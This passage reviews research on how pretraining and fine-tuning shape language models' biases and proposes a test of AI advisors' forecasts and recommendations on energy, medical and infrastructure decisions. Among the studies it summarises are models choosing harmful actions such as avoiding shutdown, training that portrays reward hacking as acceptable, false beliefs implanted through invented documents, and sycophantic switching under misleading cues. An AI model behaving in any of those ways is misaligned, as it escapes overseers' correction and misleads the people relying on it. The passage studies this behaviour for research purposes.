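In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of sample instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each of the four combinations with three seeds, which produced 12 models.

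They then scored every model on 32 biases, using tests from Malberg and colleagues for 30 of them, and checked which models had similar scores. If biases come mainly from pretraining, the OLMo models should resemble one another whatever their fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning matters more, the models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 should have similar scores instead.

The models grouped better by pretrained model than by fine-tuning data, with silhouette scores of 0.104 and 0.028 respectively. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter, better separated groups. Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

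Even 0.104 is a low score, though. Models built on different pretrained models were, on average, only about 12% farther apart than models built on the same one. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and internal design, not just training text, so the study can't show that the text caused the difference.

Status quo bias was among the 32 biases, and its scores were erratic. Positive scores in the table mean a preference for the current option:

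| Pretrained model and fine-tuning data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| T5, Flan | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Two of the OLMo models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 strongly preferred change, while the third, which differed only in its seed, preferred the status quo. Itzhak and colleagues also checked whether their three runs, taken together, matched the original developers' model fine-tuned on the same dataset. The runs matched for about two-thirds of the biases, but not for status quo bias in either OLMo or T5. The original developers' T5 scored 0.86, far above any of the three new runs.

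The averages don't support pretraining as the source either. T5 scored about 0.20 higher than OLMo, and Flan about 0.23 higher than Tulu-2. Both differences are much smaller than the 0.80 gap between two OLMo models with the same pretraining and fine-tuning data. The general finding about 32 biases therefore doesn't establish where status quo bias comes from.

### Before and after fine-tuning

A more direct way to study fine-tuning is to test the same model before and after. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, did this for omission bias and the tendency to answer "no." They concluded that both probably arise when developers fine-tune models to be chatbots.

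*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong biases. A pretrained model might show no steady bias because it hardly followed the questions, so Centaur is more informative. Its results suggest that fine-tuning does not automatically produce these biases and that the choice of training examples matters.

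Human ratings may introduce the bias. If raters prefer answers that avoid recommending a drastic step, fine-tuning on their ratings will make such answers more common. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that researchers warn that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI." The researchers' evidence comes from one family of models. Lee and colleagues tested omission bias in more models, but they changed only the prompts and left the effects of training to future work.

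Fine-tuning also seems to be the main source of some other biases. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark from the user that a wrong answer seems right. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer with it. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times before fine-tuning and about 5,950 times after. The Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models also switched far less often before fine-tuning. An AI advisor that recommends the gas plant because the utility's staff seem attached to it may therefore have learned this in fine-tuning, whatever its training data contained about reactors.

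Qwen 2.5 was the exception, with about 5,580 switches before fine-tuning and 3,680 after. Gupta and colleagues note that its developers had used earlier chatbots to filter the pretraining text and write some of it, which might explain the result. If it does, tendencies that one model acquires in fine-tuning can reach another through pretraining, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two stages.

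These findings are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues. Suppose two pretrained models show no bias, and after fine-tuning on the same examples one has a bias score of 0.4 and the other 0.1. A researcher who compared each model before and after fine-tuning would attribute the bias to fine-tuning, while one who compared the two finished models would attribute the difference in their scores to pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which a latent bias forms in pretraining and becomes visible after fine-tuning.

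### Fine-tuning that rewards caution

Fine-tuning can make forecasts more cautious even when the examples have little to do with the subject of the forecast. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B on sample answers that were harmless, helpful or honest, such as a refusal to explain how to make a bomb. When a version was trained on all three kinds, 98% of its answers described the model as a risk-averse investor, whereas the starting model's answers mostly described it as neutral. The fine-tuned model also put less money into a gamble, and instructions to take more risk did not easily reverse its caution.

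Ouyang and colleagues then had the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predict future investment. The average score fell from 0.124 for the starting model to 0.050 after harmlessness training and to 0.001 after training on all three principles. Fine-tuning can therefore also produce the belief component of the bias, so a tester who finds that an advisor's forecasts are too low can't assume that the failure record caused them.

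Training on any one of the three principles lowered the average forecast score but made the scores better predictors of what companies went on to spend. Training on all three eliminated the scores' predictive value. This loss might reflect damage to a small model more than learned prudence, since the training used only about 135 examples. Risk aversion also differs from status quo bias. A risk-averse advisor might recommend replacing an old gas plant that is likely to break down.

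Pretraining can also influence what fine-tuning rewards. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers as human raters would, and they usually build it from a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same human preferences but started from either Llama or Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about love and friendship. The difference was durable, although more preference data might have been expected to remove it. The study did not test caution, but caution could differ in the same way. Two developers who used identical ratings but different pretrained models might then produce advisors that differ in how readily they recommend a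 change.

### Implanting a belief with documents

Some experiments change the training text and observe the effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that treated a false claim as true. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 40,000 such documents, including imitation news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

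One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The false belief affected tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven. It could also affect rough estimates of indirectly related things, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. The models mostly kept their false beliefs when another model argued against them over several turns. In a similar test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. If an advisor had learned a completion rate for reactors that was too low, asking it to reason longer might not correct the error.

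The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. An exaggerated failure rate for reactors is much more plausible, so a model might learn it more easily. But the invented documents all supported one explicit claim, whereas real accounts of reactors disagree with one another and rarely give a failure rate. A model would have to estimate the rate from many separate stories. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, so their results don't show whether a skewed collection of true stories has the same effect.

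A model's statements after such training can also differ from its later behavior. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favorably. The researchers had hoped that this training would also keep models that later learned to reward hack from misbehaving more broadly, but it did not. Jose and Stastny found that documents can steer later behavior predictably when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they must override an existing one.

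For an advisor that already associates reactors with failure, extra documents about successful reactors might raise its stated forecasts and leave its recommendations unchanged.

### Changing the tone of pretraining

The closest existing experiment to a direct test of the inheritance claim used text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, varying only the documents about AI systems. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI with goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. They had written the added documents to match some of the scenarios and kept the other scenarios for comparison.

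| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, matching scenarios | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra accounts of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra accounts of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training text, so a small amount of writing about a subject can have a large effect. The good examples had far more influence than the bad ones, whose effect did not extend to the other scenarios. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each model with only one seed, so chance could plausibly explain a rise from 45% to 51%, but a fall to 9% is much harder to explain that way.

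The order changed after all four models received the same fine-tuning. The model trained on extra accounts of bad behavior now made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on the usual text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for fine-tuning to correct. The model trained on good examples kept its advantage. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, it chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the usual text.

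Adding accounts of failed reactors to the training data could likewise have little effect on a finished advisor, or even the opposite of the expected effect. But the parallel is loose. The documents showed AI systems making choices, and the researchers then told the model it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose. Accounts of failed reactors contain evidence about reactors, not examples of how an advisor behaves. Stories about consultants who recommend keeping the old plant would be a closer parallel.

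Such experiments are rare partly because they require so much computing. Each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced Nvidia chip. But adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After fine-tuning, the rate of harmful choices was 15.2% with late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout. A researcher could therefore test reactor stories on an existing pretrained model.

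### Two proposed tests with clinical trials

In April 2026, Lee proposed two experiments on whether models inherit the optimism of scientific journals, but reported no results for either.

The first test is whether models overestimate success. A researcher would choose 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, give several models only the information available when each trial began, and ask them for its probability of success. Lee expects the models to give overly high probabilities to trials that failed.

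High forecasts for failed trials would not be enough to show optimism, though. If 60 of 100 trials succeed and a model gives every trial a 60% chance, its forecasts for the failures look far too high, but its average forecast is exactly right. The researcher should compare the average forecast with the actual success rate and check whether the model remembers the results, as in Fezzi's later study of cancer trials. The pessimism Fezzi found doesn't refute Lee's prediction, because those forecasts were about whether trials would be completed, not whether the treatments worked.

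The other experiment would supply records of related trials in the prompt and compare forecasts under five conditions:

- no records;
- successful trials only;
- failed trials only;
- both successful and failed trials;
- both, with the cause of each failure classified.

Lee predicts that records of successes alone will make forecasts less accurate than no records, and that records of classified failures will help most. Lee would also vary the number of failure records from 10 to 200 to see whether the effect grows.

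This design would test how a model uses a record it is given, which is easier to study than what it learned in training, but a positive result would not show that pretraining had caused the original error. The researcher would also need to control the amount of text, since a prompt with both kinds of trial could help simply by being longer. If the researcher chose the trials so that half had failed, the model might also mistake 50% for the real base rate.

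Lee's classification separates studies with flawed methods, sound studies that found no effect, and cases where the cause is unclear, but it has no obvious place for a trial that stopped because its sponsor ran out of money. A version for energy would need a category like that for reactor projects that ended because gas was cheap.

Lee also suggests comparing medical specialties. If models were most overoptimistic in the specialties whose journals most exaggerate success, publication bias would be a more likely cause. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because specialties differ in other ways, such as how hard their trials are to predict.

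### What failures can teach a model

A record of failures can also make a model more accurate. Lee cites a 2025 chemistry study by Toniato and colleagues, *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, which found that including failed reactions in a language model's training improved its predictions. Chemists try reactions they have some reason to expect will work, so even a failed attempt contains useful information.

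A record of a failed chemical reaction is most useful when it shows what the chemist tried, because the model can then compare the reaction with similar ones that worked. A news story about a cancelled nuclear reactor may report the protests and the lost money but omit the design, the contract terms and the price of gas. A model trained on many such stories could learn that reactor projects fail without learning which ones are likely to fail.

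Better records of failure could improve a model's ranking of projects. But if the training data contained too many failures, the model's average forecast of success could be too low. Platt scaling could then correct the average. Removing the failures from the training data might also raise it, but the model would lose information that helps it tell good projects from bad ones.

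## How to measure the bias in energy, medicine and infrastructure advice

No published study appears to compare an advisor's forecasts with its recommendations on real decisions about power plants, drugs and railways. The test proposed here would do so by combining parts of earlier designs, but nobody has run it. It covers the third and fourth links in the chain, the forecast and the recommendation. It can give only indirect evidence about the second link, what the model learned in training, and none about the first.

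For each decision, the tester describes a new option and an existing one, using only facts available on the day of the decision. The model estimates each option's probability of success. In a new conversation, the tester gives the model the same description and adds what would be gained or lost if each option succeeded or failed. The model then estimates both probabilities again and recommends one option. The conversations must be separate because a model's estimates can change once a question mentions losses.

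A single forecast is also noisy. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, giving a probability each time. About half the variation in the answers came from differences in that reasoning, so the tester should average forecasts from several conversations.

### One decision from each field

| | Energy | Medicine | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New option | Build a reactor | Give a new drug | Build a rail line |
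| Incumbent option | Extend a gas plant | Give standard care | Widen a road |
| Success | In service, at most 50% over budget | Patient alive after two years, disease no worse | Open, at most 50% over budget |
| Source of outcomes | Owners' accounts, regulators' filings | Results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov | Owners' accounts, audit reports |
| Base rate, new option | 45% of 196 nuclear projects | Earlier trials of similar drugs | 73% of 372 rail projects |
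| Base rate, incumbent | 85% of 136 fossil-fuel projects | Standard-care groups in earlier trials | 90% of 2,086 road projects |

The percentages come from the cost data of Flyvbjerg and colleagues, which leave out abandoned projects. If owners abandoned one reactor in five after starting work, the success rate for reactors would fall from 45% to 36%. The fossil-fuel and road figures are also too broad, since they are not specific to life extensions or road widenings.

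A new type of reactor may have no past projects to compare it with. Fusion developers already face this problem and, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), build mixed reference classes from conventional reactors, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects. Testers who do the same should report how much the base rate changes when they leave out one of those groups.

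The tester should ask about costs and benefits separately, because a rail line can open on budget and carry few passengers. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* reports that the benefits of rail projects fell 25% short of their forecasts on average, compared with 5% for roads. The budget in the question must also be defined the same way as those in the reference class. The British figures use estimates without a reserve for risk, and a project is less likely to exceed a budget that includes one.

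Medicine has an advantage over energy and infrastructure because a randomized trial reports an outcome for each option. Fezzi's 75% trial completion rate is a ready-made base rate, but whether a trial finishes is weak evidence about which treatment a patient should get. A utility that builds a reactor never learns how extending the gas plant would have gone, so the tester has to score reactor forecasts on the reactors that utilities chose to build, and extension forecasts on the plants that owners chose to extend. Both groups may have had better prospects than the projects that owners rejected.

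The tester chooses the payoffs. Suppose the reactor is worth 100 if it succeeds and −40 if it fails, while extending the gas plant is worth 40 or −10. At the base rates in the table, the reactor has an expected value of about 23 and the extension about 32, so the advisor should recommend the extension. It should recommend the reactor instead if the reactor's chance of success is above about 52%.

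The payoffs should vary between items so that a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. Smolin and Wilder's payoffs justified action at probabilities between 5% and 33%. A test of advice about new projects also needs decisions where a 60% chance of success is too low to justify going ahead.

### Swapping the label and repeating the question

A test for status quo bias can swap which option is described as the utility's current plan. In one version, the utility currently plans to extend its gas plant, and in the other, it currently plans to build a reactor. The costs, risks and remaining work are the same in both. Labeling the plan is cleaner than labeling the plant, because an existing gas plant differs from an unbuilt reactor in more than its label. In medicine, the label can go on a hospital's treatment protocol, and in infrastructure, on a region's transport plan.

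The model may treat the label as evidence that a plan is good, because planners usually have reasons for adopting one. For half of the items, the tester should state that the label was assigned at random, as Jhang did. If the label affects the model's answers only when its origin is unexplained, the model is probably inferring that somebody had a good reason for the plan. Informed advice like Jhang's is also worth including, because a model that ignores even good advice may not be responding to the details of the question.

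A model can change its answer even when a question is repeated exactly, so a tester who swaps the labels on a set of options also needs to measure how often the recommendation changes without a swap. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions and then changed only the labels of the answer options. The score was 39 both times, but 11 answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. When they repeated the original questions exactly, four answers changed.

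Satla and Nagaraj also asked models to choose freely among four meaningless identifiers. One Cohere model chose "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 chose the first option all 50 times. If the gas plant were always option A and always came first, either habit could look like a preference for gas, so the test has to vary both the letters and the order.

### Reversing "yes" and "no"

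The tester should also ask some questions in reverse, for example whether the utility should approve the reactor and whether it should reject it.

One such reversal is not enough, as Huang (2026) found in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which tested ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas. In a yes/no question, the answer word, its position and the verdict all change together. Huang separated them by varying the order of the answers and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect.

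Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had an effect of −0.91 in the ordinary reversal. Of this, −0.70 was bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 was bias toward the answer printed last. With neutral labels, GPT-5.6 Luna had a bias of 0.42 toward whichever answer affirmed the question. The ordinary reversal alone would have missed this bias, because it showed an effect of only −0.08.

Free-text answers avoid most of the problem. Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model record which course they chose. Two judge models from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. A test should therefore ask for the main recommendation as a free-text choice between two named options, with yes/no questions as a supplement. Advice about reactors may be harder to classify than answers to a moral dilemma, though, because an advisor can recommend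 another study instead of either option.

### Hiding names and adding history

A project's name can prompt a model to recall what it has learned about the project. When Fezzi gave models only a cancer trial's title and registry number, they ranked the trials almost as well as they did from a full description without enrollment figures, with the AUC falling by at most 0.016. The tester should therefore ask about each project with and without its name. The recognition check is still necessary when the name is hidden, because the models could often identify trials from their designs.

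If forecasts are lower when the name is visible, the model may be reacting to bad publicity or drawing on useful information about the project. Comparing both sets of forecasts with outcomes can show which.

The descriptions also need to be equally persuasive. In one of Chu and Hou's experiments, some invented brands had descriptions that claimed clinical evidence and others had plain descriptions. The models never recommended an invented brand with a plain description in 1,414 valid trials. A test would be unfair if it described a reactor the way a developer would and a gas plant the way an engineer would.

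To study the effect of the failure record, the tester varies the history in the question:

- no history;
- vivid accounts of three failed reactors;
- the full reference-class rate, meaning that 89 of 196 nuclear projects finished at most 50% over budget;
- the full rate and the same three accounts.

True stories are evidence, so a model may be right to lower its forecast after reading the three accounts alone. The last condition is more informative because the stories should hardly change the forecast there. If the three reactors are among the 196, the rate already includes them. Even if they were extra cases, they would lower the success rate only from 45.4% to 44.7%. A ten-point drop would therefore show that the model gives vivid failures too much weight, unless those reactors are especially similar to the new one. The other conditions should include neutral text of the same length, in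 case longer questions alone change the answers.

### Scoring the answers

The test has three main measures:

- Forecast error is the mean forecast minus the observed success rate, calculated separately for new and incumbent options. An error of −10 points means that the forecasts are too pessimistic.
- The label effect is how often the model recommends an option when it is the current plan, minus how often it recommends the same option when the other one is.
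- The choice component is, as before, how often the model recommends the incumbent, minus how often its own forecasts favor it.

The first measure requires testing the model on both options, because a model that is 10 points too pessimistic about both reactors and gas plants may be pessimistic in general rather than biased toward gas.

Only outcomes that first became public after the model's training cutoff should count toward forecast error. An outcome can become public long before a registry or official report records it. Label swaps don't need this restriction because they compare two answers about the same project and require no outcome. They can use old or invented projects, which makes a large sample much easier to collect.

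Suppose the tester asks about 1,000 decisions. Nobody knows each project's true chance of success, so the tester corrects the model's forecasts using the outcomes of other projects and treats the results as calibrated. The invented results are:

| Basis for the decision | Share favoring the new option |
|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasts | 85% |
| The model's own forecasts | 70% |
| The model's actual recommendations | 55% |

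The belief component (85% minus 70%) and the choice component (70% minus 55%) are each 15 percentage points, so the model recommends the new option 30 percentage points less often than it should.

Careless choices could produce the same choice component without any preference for the incumbent. Suppose the model contradicts its own forecasts 37.5% of the time, whichever option they favor. It would reject the new option in about 263 of the 700 decisions where its forecasts favor it, and choose it in about 113 of the other 300. It would again recommend the new option 550 times in total. This is a realistic concern because the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested often contradicted their own forecasts.

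The tester should therefore count the cases where the model abandons the new option separately from those where it abandons the incumbent. If the model abandons the new option in 150 of the 700 decisions and never abandons the incumbent, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Some asymmetry can still arise by accident. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* also covers agents that choose the better option more often than the worse one but not always. Such an agent makes more mistakes when the options are close, and more of the close decisions may favor one option than the other.

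Counting contradictions also treats small and large mistakes alike. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* instead measures the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action according to its beliefs. Keeping an incumbent worth 30 loses 1 if the rejected new project is worth 31, and 42 if it is worth 72. In that study, the researchers had to use a game-playing agent's moves to infer what it valued, but the calculation is much simpler when the payoffs are stated.

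### How many decisions the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. It works equally well for two versions of the same question. With one answer to each version, it simplifies to:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. *d* is the smallest effect the tester wants to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For *d* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.5:

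*n* = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 784

The test would need about 784 pairs of questions to detect a 5-point label effect. Each pair scores 1 if the recommendation follows the label, −1 if it goes against it and 0 if it doesn't change. This estimate assumes a standard deviation of 0.5, which means that about a quarter of the recommendations change, for example 15% toward the current plan and 10% away from it. If only a tenth changed, about 306 pairs would be enough.

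With 32 pairs and the same standard deviation, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 25 points or more. Jhang got much more precise results from 32 decisions by asking for probabilities, which hardly changed in the stronger models. Recommendations are binary, so they need larger samples.

Asking each question several times makes the results more precise, up to a limit. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature setting to make its answers less random, because this changes the behavior under study and can even make the results less precise.

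Collecting more answers can't make up for testing too few distinct decisions. If the 784 pairs were variations on 30 reactors, they would contain much less information than pairs drawn from 784 separate projects. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the margin of error on one reading test. Offsetting an increase that large would take about nine times as many questions.

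Templates make it practical to write hundreds of items. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 of their generated cases by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the test. But cases from the same template may be related. Separate conclusions about energy, medicine and infrastructure would require about 784 pairs for each field.

### Why power plants and railways are the hardest cases

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the average time from final investment decision to opening ranges from one to 14 years, depending on the type of project. An AI model that forecasts the cost of a reactor approved today may no longer be in use when the final cost is known.

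Evaluators can shorten the wait for results by choosing projects that were approved years ago and are due to finish soon, but the model's training data may then include years of news about their delays. They can also ask about earlier events, such as whether construction will start on schedule or whether the next official cost estimate will rise by more than 10%, but an accurate forecast of a construction date is only modest evidence that the model can forecast the final cost.

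Early results could also be misleading. Among railways approved in the same year, small and well-run ones tend to open first, so an early count would make railways look too successful. Early cancellations would have the opposite effect. The tester can avoid both problems by holding every project to the same standard, such as opening within eight years at no more than 50% over budget, and waiting until the deadline passes. Projects still under construction by then count as missing the standard rather than as unknown.

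Medical outcomes arrive faster and have better records, but they are still scarce. The completion rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in Fezzi's 136 later trials, and about 12 points in the 43 trials that could not have been in the training data of either Claude or GPT-5.5. The models' estimates in the main sample were too pessimistic by 4 to 10 points, so neither group is large enough to measure an error of that size precisely.

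### Results that would count against inheritance

If models inherit bias from the failure record, their forecasts should be too pessimistic where the record exaggerates failure, and those forecasts should make them more likely to recommend the existing option. Several results would contradict this for a particular model and field.

The forecasts might be accurate or too high even where the record focuses on failure, as it may for contested data centers. A preference for the incumbent would then need another explanation, such as a label effect. Alternatively, the forecasts might be too low but almost never change which option looks better. In that case, the belief component would be close to zero, and the record's influence on the advice would be negligible.

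A model might also be equally pessimistic about reactors, drugs and a fictional technology with no history, which would suggest general caution instead. The tester would have to state a success rate for the fictional technology in the question and check whether the model's forecast falls below it.

The experiment with vivid failures can't settle the matter, because a model may respond differently to accounts in a question than to accounts in its training data.

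A pattern across project types would be stronger evidence. If coverage exaggerated failure most for reactors, less for railways and least for solar farms, then forecasts should be furthest too low for reactors, less so for railways and least so for solar farms. Researchers would first have to count the coverage of each type.

### Matching the remedy to the error

| Error | Remedy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
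| Forecasts for new options are too low | Supply the reference-class rate, or correct the forecasts with past outcomes | The past projects may be a poor match |
| Vivid failures outweigh the full rate | Put the rate beside the accounts and explain that it includes them | The model may ignore a real warning, such as a flaw in the same design |
| The recommendation follows the label | Leave out the label and state switching costs as an amount | The description may omit good reasons for the current plan |
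| Recommendations contradict the forecasts | Calculate the choice from the forecasts and payoffs | The payoffs may omit rights or harms, and forecasting errors remain |
| The answer depends on "yes" or "no" | Ask for a free-text choice between named options | A second model may misread an unclear answer |

Correcting the bias may take more than one remedy. In the worked case, calculating choices from the model's existing forecasts would raise recommendations for the new option from 55% to 70%, but raising them further, to 85%, would require better forecasts.

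A general instruction to resist the status quo is riskier than any remedy in the table. The models that Malberg and colleagues tested already preferred change on average, so the instruction could make their advice worse. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that some reductions in omission bias came with more bias toward action.

Reaching the right overall percentage doesn't prove that a remedy worked. Suppose that, after the correction, the advisor recommends the new option in exactly 85% of the 1,000 decisions but chooses those decisions at random. It would make about 255 errors, not many fewer than the minimum of 300 before the correction. It would also recommend the new option in about 128 of the 150 decisions where the incumbent was better. A developer should check every remedy on decisions where the incumbent is better.
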